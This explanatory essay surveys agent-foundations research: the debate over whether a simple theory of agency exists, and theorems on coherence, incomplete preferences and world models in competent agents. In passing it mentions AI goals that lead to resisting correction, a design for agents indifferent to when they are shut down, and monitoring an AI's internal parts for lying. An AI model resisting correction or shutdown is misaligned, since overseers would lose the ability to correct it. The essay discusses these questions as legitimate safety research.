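How much the project's failure should lower belief in a simple theory of agency depends on how likely the project was to succeed if such a theory exists. MIRI had warned at the outset that most things it tried would not work, which fits a high chance of failure even if there is a theory to find. But someone who shared Soares's confidence in 2019 should lower their belief more. If they thought the project had an even chance of success given a simple theory, and a 95% chance of failure without one, their belief that one exists should fall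 from 50% to 34%.

The project's failure is mainly evidence about timing. Soares gave up partly because the work was going too slowly, given how soon he thought AGI might arrive, even though he had colleagues and money that the 2014 agenda had lacked. The failure is hardly evidence about whether a theory could describe trained neural networks, because the project was an attempt to avoid using them.

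Secrecy weakens the evidence further, because outsiders know that the project failed but can't examine the work to see why. The table splits the same invented failure rates by cause.

| Outcome | Chance if a simple theory exists | Chance if none exists | Resulting probability that one exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 15% | 5% | 75% |
| Failure because the project's theory was flawed | 10% | 40% | 20% |
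| Failure for another reason | 75% | 55% | 58% |
| Failure for an unknown reason | 85% | 95% | 47% |

Outsiders would have good reason to become much more sceptical if they could see that the theory was flawed, but they might even become slightly more confident that a theory exists if they could see that MIRI had simply managed the project badly. Since they can't tell which happened, the two possibilities nearly cancel out. Publication would have let other researchers look for the flaw or try to carry out the project properly, though it might not have settled the matter, because Soares could see everything and still didn't know.

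## The dispute over whether this belief divides researchers, since 2018

While MIRI's project was under way, researchers elsewhere argued about the belief that seemed to lie behind it. In September 2018, Ngo called this belief "realism about rationality". He thought his doubts about it were closely tied to his doubts about agent foundations. Some of the people he disagreed with replied that they didn't hold the belief either, and that their research didn't depend on it. If they were right, finding out whether agency is simple would do little to settle which research is worth doing.

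### Momentum and fitness

Ngo compared intelligence with momentum and evolutionary fitness, two other useful concepts. Momentum is mass times velocity, $p = mv$. This equation is exact, and people can use it to prove, for example, that when two railway wagons collide on a frictionless track, their total momentum is the same before and after, whatever they carry. Evolutionary fitness, roughly an organism's expected number of descendants, is just as important in biology, but nobody can write a simple equation that gives an animal's fitness in terms of its traits. Thick fur, for example, helps a fox in the Arctic but harms it in a desert. Ngo argued that biologists will never find such an equation, because it would have to describe practically the whole organism, its genes and its surroundings.

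Someone who expects intelligence to resemble momentum will also find it natural to think, for example, that there is one ideal way to make decisions and that contradictory preferences are bad even when they do no visible harm. Ngo didn't say that these ideas are all false. He was optimistic about describing the world mathematically in general, but less optimistic about describing reasoning that way, because human brains, animal brains and neural networks are all messy. He granted that people do well at tasks evolution never prepared them for, which suggests a general ability. But an animal can also thrive in a new habitat, and that doesn't make its fitness any easier to describe mathematically.

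He refused to count AIXI as a simple theory of intelligence, for the same reason that he wouldn't call physics a simple theory of biology. His test was therefore stricter than the existence claim, which someone could defend by pointing to AIXI.

A conversation about morality prompted the essay. Ngo told a friend that his moral intuitions might contradict one another and that he could live with this. The friend said that was like having an intuition that 51 is prime and accepting it as an axiom. The friend thought such a contradiction would break Ngo's thinking if someone scaled his brain up enormously. Ngo replied that a much smarter agent could still be an odd collection of parts, as people are, and that there might be no single correct way to scale him up.

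### Evolution without exact fitness

Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, later reviewed the essay and said its main problem was the word "realism". He argued that tables and chairs are real but don't have precise mathematical models, so whether rationality is real doesn't determine how well mathematics can describe it. Another reader disliked the name because it suggests that people who hold the view are being realistic.

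Demski also thought Ngo had misidentified what motivated the research. He considered rationality closer to fitness than to momentum, believed that most people around MIRI agreed, and thought the research mattered anyway. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) quotes his earlier comment that he didn't think there was "a true rationality out there in the world". He worked on agent foundations because he was still confused, and making AI safe seemed fairly hopeless while people were so confused about what they were trying to make safe.

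In his version of the comparison, MIRI was telling biologists they should want to invent the theory of evolution, which would explain why different animals have so much in common. MIRI's critics were answering that biologists don't need to know about evolution.

Daniel Filan, a researcher who had once been an intern at MIRI, added that the theory of evolution contains exact mathematics even though fitness is hard to determine. He mentioned the Price equation. When offspring inherit a trait unchanged, it says that

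$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}},$$

where $z$ is the trait, $w$ is an individual's number of offspring, and a bar marks an average. Suppose half the beetles in a wood are green ($z=0$) and leave one offspring each, while half are brown ($z=1$) and leave three. The covariance is 0.5 and the average number of offspring is 2, so the brown share rises by 0.25, from 50% to 75%. The equation is exact, but someone still has to go into the wood to find out why brown beetles leave more offspring.

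Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who shared many of Ngo's doubts, accepted that the mathematics of natural selection had probably influenced medicine, but doubted that a better understanding of what makes particular animals fit had done much for anyone. He said that people who want to know how antidepressants work do better to study what happens when an animal takes one. Filan suggested that evolution explains why doctors shouldn't prescribe antibiotics unnecessarily. Shah thought doctors would have learnt this without the theory, but more slowly and after more deaths. He concluded that an inexact theory can help when people have to get everything right the first time. This was a substantial concession, because MIRI thinks alignment is such a case. Shah said he still wouldn't be convinced that MIRI's strategy was the right one.

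### How much an inexact theory can support

Shah's main objection was that people could use an inexact theory to reason about things directly related to it, but not about things two or more steps away. By contrast, engineers can build search engines on many layers, but only because each layer is so dependable. A programmer who writes "x + y" in Python, for example, can rely on getting the sum without thinking about the circuits that calculate it. Shah saw at least two steps in MIRI's plan, from the theory to machine learning and from machine learning to AGI.

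Each added step makes failure more likely. If, for illustration, each step independently has a 90% chance of holding, two steps both hold 81% of the time, but ten steps all hold only 35% of the time. Filan replied that a good design can tolerate failures. A computer can keep working when some of its transistors fail because engineers designed the higher layers to allow for this. To allow for errors in a theory of reasoning, designers would have to know how wrong the theory might be. Shah would be surprised if such a theory ever came with useful limits on its errors, noting that theories of how neural networks handle new data mostly don't.

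Issa Rice's wiki breaks Shah's argument into three premises: imprecise theories can't support anything two levels up, real AGI is at least two levels above MIRI's theories, and those theories will always be imprecise. But Rice and Manheim define an imprecise theory as one that can scale to at most one level, which makes the first premise true by definition. The argument then depends on how many levels there are and how far a given theory reaches, and nobody had measured either. A commenter on an earlier version of Rice's analysis suggested a better test: whether people can estimate how much accuracy they lose as they move away from the theory. Newtonian mechanics passes this test easily, and economists keep using a model of perfectly rational people because they have some idea of how far it is from the truth.

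Demski proposed a different way to reach high confidence, based on computer security. A defender needs an argument that rests on a few very likely assumptions, not an exact model of every attacker. Shah answered that the assumptions have to be about the system people actually build, and that an inexact theory of reasoning makes them hard even to state. That seems a serious difficulty for a large neural network.

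The participants turned out to have meant different things by rejecting realism. Filan had imagined a world in which theories of rationality could be only about as precise as theories of liberalism, or explanations of why the industrial revolution began in England. Demski disagreed with that view, but accepted that, if true, it would make a big difference to which research was worth doing. He expected something like the mathematics of population genetics, with proper equations and greatly simplified models. Filan hoped for a theory about as neat as electromagnetism. So Demski's research did depend on how far mathematics can describe agency, though it did not need a theory nearly as precise as those in physics.

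The belief clearly mattered for two others. Filan said that without it he would be more interested in experiments on deep learning and less interested in AIXI. Shah said that with it he would be closer to accepting MIRI's case. Another participant wanted a count of how many people considered this their own point of disagreement rather than somebody else's. Such a count would have been better evidence than a few people's descriptions of their own motives.

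The exchange also revealed a disagreement that had little to do with simplicity. Shah and Demski were both pessimistic that anyone would find a theory in time to affect real AI systems. But Demski was so pessimistic about aligning AI without a theory that he worked on the assumption that one could be found in time. He also thought he was better suited to that work. Someone who thinks other methods have a fair chance has much less reason to make that assumption.

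### Kosoy's argument from Occam's razor

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of learning agents, argued that people should expect a simple theory of agency. In her argument, people should prefer simpler theories, by Occam's razor, and a general theory should be simpler than a full description of any one thing it covers. A theory of planets should be simpler than a detailed description of the Earth, and a theory of atoms should be simpler still. Biology and economics study more particular things than physics does, and their theories are messier.

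Kosoy placed rationality at the simple end of this scale, before physics, because it consists of the rules for finding correct theories, including theories of physics. She agreed that any particular mind is complicated, because it has adapted to its hardware, goals and surroundings and has accidental flaws. But she thought a theory of all possible minds could leave those details out, just as evolutionary theory doesn't have to list the quirks of every species on Earth.

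Ngo found this argument partly persuasive but didn't accept its conclusion. He said that intelligence lets people understand physics, but that this doesn't make intelligence simple or fundamental, just as mathematics lets people analyse tic-tac-toe but is far more complex than the game. He added that people mostly reason by linking vague concepts and spotting patterns, and that nobody is close to formalising this process. Another commenter suggested that both sides could be right about what is fundamental, because people need to reason before they can discover physics, but reasoners are made of matter that obeys physics.

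Ngo's example does show that "simple" doesn't follow from "fundamental". Occam's razor helps people choose between theories that explain the same facts, but it can't guarantee that a short theory will explain them. Kosoy's argument is more persuasive as a reason to keep looking, since she would expect brains to be messy even if a simple general theory exists. A commenter called Villiam made a similar point about astronomy. People who insisted that planets move in circles were wrong, but they were closer to the eventual answer than people who said that no simple rule would ever fit. Ngo replied that planets are a favourable example, and that on questions like what makes people happy or a new company succeed, experimenters may make progress while theorists write elegant equations that rest on unjustified simplifications.

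Even if Kosoy is right that a simple theory of agency exists, it doesn't follow that the theory would help make AI safe. Ngo suspected that a general theory of intelligence would support only broad claims, for example that agents achieve less when other agents oppose them, and that these wouldn't make AI much safer. Kosoy expected more and compared it to computational complexity theory, which can show that any program for a task will be slow on large cases, even though it doesn't provide the best program. She hoped engineers could similarly use a theory of alignment to learn which guarantees are possible, as they use theory in cryptography. They would still have to check that a real system meets the theory's assumptions.

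### The limit of perfect rationality

After reading Demski's review, Ngo restated his position in 2020. He now thought the core disagreement was about how much people can learn from the limiting case of arbitrarily high intelligence about the AI systems that worry them. He still thought fitness was a useful concept, but "perfect fitness" made no sense to him. Biologists would probably not have discovered evolution by imagining organisms that live forever or have unlimited numbers of children. Similarly, one mind can be more intelligent than another even if there is no such thing as perfect rationality. If so, researchers will learn more by studying how existing minds work than by proving theorems about ideal ones.

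Demski agreed in part and had begun to study agents that are only partly goal-directed. But he objected to Ngo citing logical induction as an example of research on the ideal case, because it was meant to describe a reasoner with limited computing power. He saw agent foundations as an attempt to take the perfect reasoner of decision theory and "drag it down to Earth". Ngo doubted that this would get far if the starting point was incoherent. Demski thought it had already proved useful, since statisticians now rely on probability theory, which began with idealised gambling.

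Logical induction partly supports both of them. A computer can run it, but its guarantees hold only in the long run. Ngo's question about what can be learned about real systems from a limit therefore still applies, though the limit here is unlimited time rather than unlimited intelligence.

### Four cases for highly reliable agent design

By 2020, people were defending and attacking highly reliable agent design for such different reasons that Rice tried to separate them. He described three possible arguments for the research, and he and Manheim added a fourth two years later.

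The incidental-utility case is only that the research produces something of value for AI safety. Wei Dai, for example, argued that studying decision theory helps people understand how an AI with a flawed decision procedure might fail. The argument doesn't require a finished theory or imply that the research is better than any other. Dai also worried that such work could speed up AI development, and gave this as a reason he had stopped doing it.

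The other cases are more ambitious, since proponents of each claim that this is the most important kind of alignment research and that nobody can align very capable AI without it. The deconfusion case is that researchers need clearer concepts to predict, find and fix problems. An imprecise theory might be enough, and they might not even need a final theory. Critics respond that other research also makes people less confused. Ngo was enthusiastic about deconfusion but wanted it to draw more on cognitive science and less on mathematics and logic. The case also depends on the assumption that people are badly confused. *We are confused about agency* describes its title phrase as a common sign of membership in the field's culture. The writer, who is deeply involved in agent foundations, is unsure whether the phrase is true.

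The precise-specification case needs a theory exact enough for engineers to build an agent from the ground up and understand how it reasons. Demski expected people to be able to do this eventually. Shah doubted that the theory would ever be precise enough, and Dewey had doubted that engineers could apply it.

The precise-specification case needs a theory that lets people satisfactorily understand and predict what at least one advanced AI system will do. The prediction case is far harder, because the theory has to do this for every AI system, including opaque neural networks that other people have built. Taken literally, meeting that requirement is impossible for arbitrary programs. A theorem that the logician Henry Rice published in 1953 shows that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program has a given property, if the property concerns what programs compute and some programs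 have it while others don't.

Defenders of the prediction case want something less literal. John Wentworth, the only researcher Rice and Manheim found explicitly pursuing it, compares his goal to statistical mechanics, which lets physicists predict the pressure of a gas without tracking every molecule. Some critics seemed to attribute the prediction case to MIRI, but Rice and Manheim found nobody there who made it, so part of the dispute may have been about a claim MIRI hadn't made.

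| Case | Theory needed | Claims it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | None; separate results are enough | None of the three in full; some results must prove useful |
| Deconfusion | Imprecise, or none | Not existence; clearer concepts must help with real AI, and in time |
| Precise specification | Exact enough to build one advanced agent | Existence and timing; application only if developers adopt the theory |
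| Prediction | Exact enough to analyse agents of any design | All three, in a demanding form |

Rice and Manheim also list what any of the three ambitious cases requires. AI safety has to matter, research on making machine-learning systems safe has to be unlikely to succeed, and at least one of the routes has to work, whether through an imprecise theory, a precise theory that engineers can use, or a theory that predicts arbitrary agents. A critic who shows that another approach is good enough can therefore reject all three cases without saying anything about agency. This fits the exchange between Demski and Shah, who disagreed a great deal about how hopeless the alternatives were.

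The case for conceptual clarity holds even if agency is as irregular as anatomy. Shah valued one advance Soares had described, that people had moved past the idea of just unplugging a dangerous AI. He considered such work useful because it is directly about AI safety, whereas research on logical uncertainty is several steps away from it. Agent foundations therefore does not necessarily provide the kind of clarity that needs the least theory.

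Building or verifying an agent from theory requires much more. Kosoy's best plan would need a formal definition of alignment, a practical algorithm, and either a proof that the algorithm is aligned or strong evidence of the kind that supports modern cryptography. If that wasn't ready in time, engineers might use a practical algorithm that resembles an impractical one proven to be aligned. Q-learning, a method for learning which actions bring the most reward, is a precedent. It has guarantees when a table stores a value for every situation and action, but no known guarantee when a deep neural network replaces the table. Her weakest plan needs only enough theory to rigorously describe every way of failing. Even that is demanding, because an engineer would have to know that the list was complete.

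### How views have moved

Ngo now says he basically endorses something very close to the realism he once criticised. He had earlier included agent foundations in a course on AGI safety as a compromise, without expecting the research to be useful. He had thought of it mainly as the study of agents with infinite computing power, but came to see it also as the study of idealised interactions between many agents. Logical induction, which uses a market of traders, fits both descriptions.

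In 2025, after leaving OpenAI, he proposed looking for a "scale-free" theory of agency, whose principles would apply to the parts of a person's mind, the whole person, companies and countries. He pictures every agent as a coalition of smaller agents that cooperate and compete. In 2026 he still argued that the principles of agency are scale-free, and that evidence from economics, sociology and politics can therefore improve technical alignment research.

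He objects that the expected-utility rule handles coalitions badly. Suppose Alice and Bob each value cake in proportion to how much they get, and merge into a single agent that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, $wU_A + (1-w)U_B$. No weight makes this agent prefer a fair split. If $w$ is 0.6, every slice adds 0.6 when Alice gets it and 0.4 when Bob does, so Alice gets the whole cake. If $w$ is 0.5, the agent is indifferent to how the cake is divided.

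The example works only if a tenth slice is worth as much as the first. If each person's utility is the square root of the number of slices, equal weights divide ten slices evenly, because $2\sqrt{5} \approx 4.5$ is more than $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$. When commenters raised diminishing returns, Ngo answered that the approach still fails once bargaining becomes slightly realistic. Alice and Bob can lie about what they want, and they can't foresee every decision. He expects them to agree on a procedure that gives neither a reason to cheat, such as letting one cut the cake and the other choose. He suggests that inside a single mind, a prediction market could settle beliefs, auctions could choose plans, and votes could settle values.

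This is an alternative to utility maximisation, and it shows that someone can reject the usual theory of ideal agents and still expect a simple one. A reply to *agency is not a natural kind* similarly argues that agency can be a sound concept even if agents don't satisfy the axioms behind coherence theorems. But Ngo's proposal is a sketch, and he calls some of its ideas half-formed. He expects the theory to work at every scale because he sees many similarities between minds, companies and countries. Such similarities are a reason to look for common principles, but may be too loose to support exact ones. One critic argued that a simple version would leave out what people most want to predict. Evolution selects the ants in a colony together, which helps explain why they cooperate, but not how millions of unrelated people run a country.

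His research changed along with his mind, which is also evidence about whether the belief divides researchers. The research partly influenced the belief, since he says developing these ideas gave him a better sense of how agent foundations could be valuable.

Ngo's plan begins with the mathematical theory. He would then search neural networks for the smaller agents it predicts, map what each one does, and monitor them for signs of lying. As an illustration of the aim, he imagines that the largest of these agents might explain 80% of the variation in an AI's choices and the next level down 80% of the remainder, for a total of 96%. One commenter expected current networks to be too messy to contain such neat parts. Ngo would work on the theory even if he thought the later steps would fail, because he believes that fundamental knowledge is usually worth pursuing. This is a good reason to do the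 research, though it gives no grounds for expecting the research to make AI safer.

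## What theorems about agents have established, 2018–2026

Ngo's plan begins with a theory of agency that nobody has written yet, but researchers have proved some general results about what competent agents must be like. They assume that an agent does well, or at least never throws money away, and derive something about its preferences or knowledge. If enough followed from competence alone, people could predict a good deal about a future AI system without knowing how it was built.

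### Paying to go in a circle

The oldest of these results concern preferences. Suppose an agent prefers option A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a cent to exchange an option for one it prefers. If it starts with C, a trader can charge it a cent to swap C for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C. The agent then has C again and is three cents poorer. Philosophers call this a money pump, and the trader can repeat it until the agent runs out of money or changes its preferences.

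People often combine this argument with a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. The theorem concerns preferences between lotteries, which are gambles with known probabilities. Levine lists its four axioms. Completeness means that, given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity rules out cycles like the one above. Continuity means that a small enough change in the probabilities doesn't reverse a preference. Independence means that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change which the agent prefers. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee should also prefer a coin toss between tea and water to a coin toss between coffee and water.

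An agent that satisfies all four axioms chooses as if it maximised expected utility. Its preferences also determine the utilities, once the best outcome is assigned 1 and the worst 0. If the agent is indifferent between some other outcome and a gamble on the best and worst outcomes, the utility of that outcome is the gamble's probability of the best one. The delivery drone valued punctual delivery at 10, late delivery at 6 and its own loss at −20. It would be indifferent between a certain late delivery and a gamble with an 87% chance of arriving on time and a 13% chance of being lost, so late delivery has a utility of 0.87 on the new scale.

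The theorem does not show that breaking its axioms leaves an agent open to losing money through exploitation. The conclusion that competent agents maximise expected utility requires showing this for every axiom, but the money pump shows it only for agents with circular preferences.

### A utility function for anything

Rohin Shah objected in 2018 that the conclusion is nearly empty even if the argument works. Imagine a robot that does nothing but twitch. Assign a utility of 1 to every history of the world in which the robot twitches at every moment, and 0 to all the others. The robot maximises that function perfectly. The same trick works for any rule of behaviour $\pi$:

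$$u(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every action in the history } h \text{ is the one } \pi \text{ prescribes,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Even an agent that loses money in a money pump can be described as maximising a utility function, for example one that values the trades themselves. So knowing that an agent maximises some utility function isn't enough to show whether it has goals that worry alignment researchers, such as goals that would lead it to gather resources or resist correction.

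The natural reply is to restrict what the utility can depend on. If it depends only on the money and goods the agent ends up with, and more money is better, then the theorem rules out paying three cents to end up with the same goods. But this restriction is an assumption about what the agent cares about, and it doesn't follow from the axioms.

Levine suggests that competition could remove inconsistent preferences, because agents that keep losing money to traders will tend to lose out to agents that don't. This is plausible for firms in a market, but for an AI system it depends on whether training penalizes the inconsistency. A model that is never offered a chain of trades during training could have circular preferences without lowering its score.

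### Options an agent can't rank

In 2023, the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that the theorems people cite don't establish that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid exploitation. His main target was completeness. Let A be a free week in Rome with €10 of spending money, A− the same week without the €10, and B a week in Kyoto. Suppose an agent prefers A to A− but has no preference between B and either week in Rome. It isn't indifferent between B and A−, because then the extra €10 in A would make it prefer A to B. It lacks a preference because it has no settled way to compare the two cities.

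Such an agent seems easy to exploit. If it starts with A and a trader offers B in exchange, it has no reason to refuse, so it may accept. If the trader then offers A− (A minus €10) for B, it may accept again, and it will have lost €10 for nothing.

Thornley answers that the agent can follow a policy of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. Once it has given up A for B, it refuses A−, a worse version of A. No series of trades can then leave it with a worse version of something it once had. Its preferences remain incomplete, because it could still have exchanged B for A− if it had started with B and never been offered A.

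This makes the agent's choices depend on its past, so two agents that own B and face the same offer may respond differently. That is unusual, but neither agent loses anything by it. A more serious problem is that an agent that refuses A− after giving up A behaves as if it preferred Kyoto. A long series of such choices could fill many of the gaps in its preferences, though how many depends on which offers it gets.

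John Wentworth and David Lorell gave what is probably the best reply later in 2023. They treat an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee in which every member has a veto. Suppose a coin toss will decide which of two deals the committee is offered. If it lands heads, the first member would gain 10 units and the second would lose 1. If it lands tails, their positions are reversed. A committee that waits for the toss will veto either deal. If it commits beforehand to accept whichever deal comes up, each member expects to gain 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5 units. Every member should therefore want the commitment, and a committee that makes many commitments of this kind acts more and more as if it had complete preferences.

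This is a good argument that agents which can foresee their choices and bind themselves will tend to fill gaps in their preferences. It doesn't show that they must fill every gap, since they can commit themselves only to deals they foresee. This matters for AI design because Thornley has proposed building AI systems that have no preference between shutting down sooner and later, so that they have no reason to spend resources on influencing when it happens. If competence forced an agent's preferences to be complete, this could not work in a very capable system. As things stand, it might work, provided that training creates the gap and later experience doesn't close it.

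### From axioms to selection

Evolution, markets and machine learning all favour systems that perform well, so in 2021 Wentworth proposed looking for "selection theorems", which would show what kinds of internal structure the successful systems have. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) describes them as conclusions about how agents represent the world, derived from guarantees about their performance. The approach assumes only that an agent does well on some set of tasks, which people can often measure, and not that the agent is rational.

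The good regulator theorem of 1970 establishes much less than people often think. As Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, it shows that at least one optimal controller chooses its action as a fixed function of the system's state, not that every good controller must contain a model of the system. That function could be trivial. If "off" is the best setting in every state, a switch stuck in the "off" position meets the theorem's condition without understanding anything about the system.

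### What a robust doctor has to know

Richens and Everitt, who work at Google DeepMind, wanted a theorem without this loophole. They considered an agent that makes a single decision, such as which drug to prescribe, from partial information. Before it decides, someone may change the environment by fixing or transforming a variable's value, or by hiding some of the agent's information. The agent is told what has changed and has to choose well without practice in the new conditions. Richens and Everitt assume that the best decision isn't the same in every environment, which excludes the stuck switch. They also assume that an observer knows the agent's utility function, and that the agent's decision doesn't alter the parts of the environment that help determine its utility.

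An invented case shows how the agent's choices give away its knowledge. A doctor scores a point for giving antibiotics to a patient with a bacterial infection, or an antiviral drug to a patient with a viral one. Normally a fraction $p$ of patients have bacterial infections, and the observer doesn't know $p$. Now suppose that, with probability $\alpha$, someone makes the infection bacterial, and otherwise leaves it alone. The chance of a bacterial infection becomes $\alpha + (1-\alpha)p$, and a perfect doctor switches to antibiotics when it passes a half. At the switching point $\alpha^*$,

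$$\alpha^* + (1-\alpha^*)\,p = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

If the doctor switches at $\alpha^* = 0.375$, then $p$ must be 0.2. The observer has learnt how common bacterial infections are just by watching prescriptions.

The proof repeats this with different mixtures of changes until it has recovered every probability and causal link among the variables that affect the score. The links have a direction. For example, curing the infection should change a doctor's view of a patient who coughs, but suppressing the cough shouldn't lead the doctor to conclude that the infection has gone. An agent that responds correctly to both changes must have the information that infections cause coughs.

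If the agent's decisions are perfect, the recovered causal model is exact, except in rare cases such as a variable that affects the spread of scores but not their average. If the agent's average score can fall short of the best by up to $\delta$, the error in each probability is at most $\gamma(\delta)$, which is zero at $\delta = 0$ and grows linearly while $\delta$ is small. A doctor allowed to fall short by 0.1 could switch anywhere between about $\alpha = 0.31$ and $\alpha = 0.44$, so the observer would learn only that $p$ is between about 0.11 and 0.27. With larger errors, the recovered model can miss weak causal links.

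The theorem limits what an agent can learn from observational data. Records of who had infections and who had coughs may be equally compatible with infections causing coughs and with coughs causing infections. If so, no learning method can use those records alone to produce an agent that copes with every such change, whatever its architecture, because anyone could infer the causal direction from the agent's choices, and the records do not determine that direction. To train such an agent, designers must include experiments in the training data or add assumptions.

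The result's weakness is that it requires the agent to do well after any change to any variable in the environment, and after any random mixture of changes. A doctor can be excellent without meeting that standard. Richens and Everitt expected that less robust agents would still reveal part of the causal model. They also expected the result to extend to decisions that change the environment. *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*, cited in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026), addresses that case.

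### Reading a map from an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that stays in one environment but has to pursue many goals. The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of moving between states never change. The agent sees the current state and doesn't choose at random. A goal can be an instruction such as "go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", a longer sequence of such instructions, or a choice between sequences. The depth $n$ of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate of $\delta$ if, for every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible.

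Let $P$ be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can question such an agent can calculate an estimate $\hat{P}$ with

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

These probabilities for every state and action make up a world model, because someone who has them can simulate the environment.

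To see how the proof works, suppose a robot can push a heavy door that opens 30% of the time. Before pushing it ten times, the robot must press one of two buttons to choose a bet. If it presses the left button, it succeeds if the door opens at most $r$ times, and if it presses the right button, it succeeds if the door opens more than $r$ times. The door has a 38% chance of opening at most twice and a 65% chance of opening at most three times, so a perfect robot presses the right button when $r$ is 2 or less and the left button when $r$ is 3 or more. An observer who sees it switch at 3 can infer that the door's probability of opening is around 0.3 without watching the door. A robot with a failure rate of 50% could switch at 2, 3 or 4, so an observer learns less from its choices.

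The example also explains the formula. Each push uses two steps of the goal, one to reach the door and push, and one for the result. The button uses one more step, so a goal of depth $n$ has room for $(n-1)/2$ pushes. The usual standard error of a proportion over that many trials is $\sqrt{2P(1-P)/(n-1)}$, and the agent's failures multiply it by $1/\sqrt{1-\delta}$.

For the door, if an agent has goals of depth 101 and a failure rate of 10%, the error in its model is at most 0.07. If the failure rate rises to 90%, the limit rises to 0.2, but goals of depth 1,001 bring it back below 0.07. So even an agent that usually fails must contain an accurate model if it can pursue very long goals. If something happens only once in a thousand attempts, though, the probability in the first agent's model could be anywhere from zero to nearly six in a thousand. People who want to use the model to check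 whether a plan is safe may care most about these rare events.

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that cares only about the next moment needs no world model. To get through a door immediately, it has to know that pushing works better than pulling, but not how often either works. An observer therefore can't infer anything definite about those probabilities, even if the agent always chooses perfectly.

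In the experiment, agents learned from increasingly long records of random movement through a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent still failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to any of them. The models extracted from the agents were nonetheless accurate on average, and their errors shrank at about the rate the theorem gives for agents that meet its assumptions. This suggests that the method can tolerate some violations of those assumptions, but it is less clear that it can work in a larger environment. The number of test goals in the proof grows with the depth, the number of actions and the square of the number of states. Even this small environment would need on the order of 100,000 test goals at depth 50, and an ordinary kitchen has too many states to list.

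The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour doesn't need an internal model, because the world is its own best model. If he meant that a general agent could do without the information in such a model, the theorem refutes him for environments of this kind. But it doesn't show that the agent plans with a model, because an enormous table listing the right action for every goal and history would also satisfy the theorem. Richens and colleagues say they have proved only that the agent's choices encode the model, and have not shown how the agent uses it.

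The two DeepMind theorems also differ in the kind of knowledge they show an agent must have. An agent needs to know more to cope with a changed environment than to pursue new goals in a familiar one. Suppose a coffee machine's light is on whenever its heater is hot. An agent can use the machine for any number of goals without knowing which causes the other. But if someone removes the bulb, only an agent that knows the heater causes the light can be relied on to keep making coffee.

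### Coin flips and hidden states

Many trained systems choose partly at random and see only part of their surroundings, but the 2025 theorem covered neither case. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to both. For agents that choose at random, the proof requires a failure rate below 50%, because an agent that tossed a coin between the left-hand and right-hand buttons every time would have a failure rate of at most 50% on those bets, and its choices would reveal nothing.

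Cifuentes also found simpler questions. The robot might choose between having the door open on its next push and having it stay shut on $k$ pushes in a row. If each push has a 30% chance of opening the door, three failures in a row are more likely (34%) than one success, but four are less likely (24%). A perfect robot therefore changes its choice between $k = 3$ and $k = 4$, from which the observer can infer that the probability is between about 0.28 and 0.32. For agents that don't choose at random, the error with such questions shrinks roughly in proportion to $(\log n)/n$, faster than in the 2025 theorem.

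His result for hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals refer to the real states, so the agent must know the probabilities to decide which bet to take. After that, it can do no better than move at random until it happens to succeed, and it may never find out that it has. Cifuentes warns that the result could fail if the agent had to hurry, and that it does fail if the goals refer only to what the agent can observe. Real AI systems will usually have observable goals, or at least receive their training signal through something observable, so people can't learn much about them from this result.

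Nayebi handles hidden states more convincingly by asking what the agent has to remember. His tests are bets on what the agent will observe after a given series of actions. If the favoured outcome has probability $\frac{1}{2} + m$, and the agent makes the wrong bet with probability $w$, then its success rate falls below the best possible by the fraction

$$\delta = w\,\frac{4m}{1+2m}.$$

For an outcome with an 80% chance, an agent that bets wrongly a fifth of the time succeeds 68% of the time instead of 80%, so $\delta$ is 0.15.

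Two situations can look identical to an agent now but have different histories. In one, the agent saw someone put a key in a drawer, and it has an 80% chance of finding the key there. In the other, it saw someone take the key away, and the chance is 20%. If its memory is the same in both, it must bet the same way, and its average shortfall is at least 0.375. An agent that does better must remember something about the key.

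Nayebi assumes only that the agent does well on average over the tests, which is closer to what a laboratory can measure than a guarantee for every goal. Under this weaker assumption, lengthening the goals no longer removes all the error, because the agent could be ignorant of a few facts and still have a good average. He also shows that a single bet reveals only which side of 50% the agent favours. To learn what probability the agent's choices imply, an observer has to offer the same bet against lotteries with various odds. Even perfect bets on what an action would lead to don't, in general, determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

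Nayebi draws bolder conclusions about how minds must be organised. If an agent faces several kinds of situation that call for opposite bets, its memory must keep track of which kind it is in, and he compares this to some functions of emotion. He also proves that two agents must divide up their experience in the same way if they do almost perfectly on the same tests and remember only the distinctions those tests require. The condition that they remember nothing more is strong, because a large network can store many distinctions that its tests don't require. Nayebi himself says that what an agent must represent depends on the tasks people test it on. So the tests explain much of the structure, and a theory of agency explains it only to the extent that very different agents face similar tests.

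### Hypotheses that leave things open

These theorems show that competent agents know something about their world. They don't explain how an agent could reason well about a world too large for any of its hypotheses to describe, one of the open problems in *Embedded Agency*. In 2020, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing a possible answer called infra-Bayesianism.

For an ordinary Bayesian agent, a hypothesis gives a probability for everything that might happen. In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis is a set of such probability distributions, so it can make definite claims about some things and leave others entirely open. The agent then chooses the policy that does best in the worst case the hypothesis allows:

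$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\mu \in H} \mathbb{E}_{\mu,\pi}[U].$$

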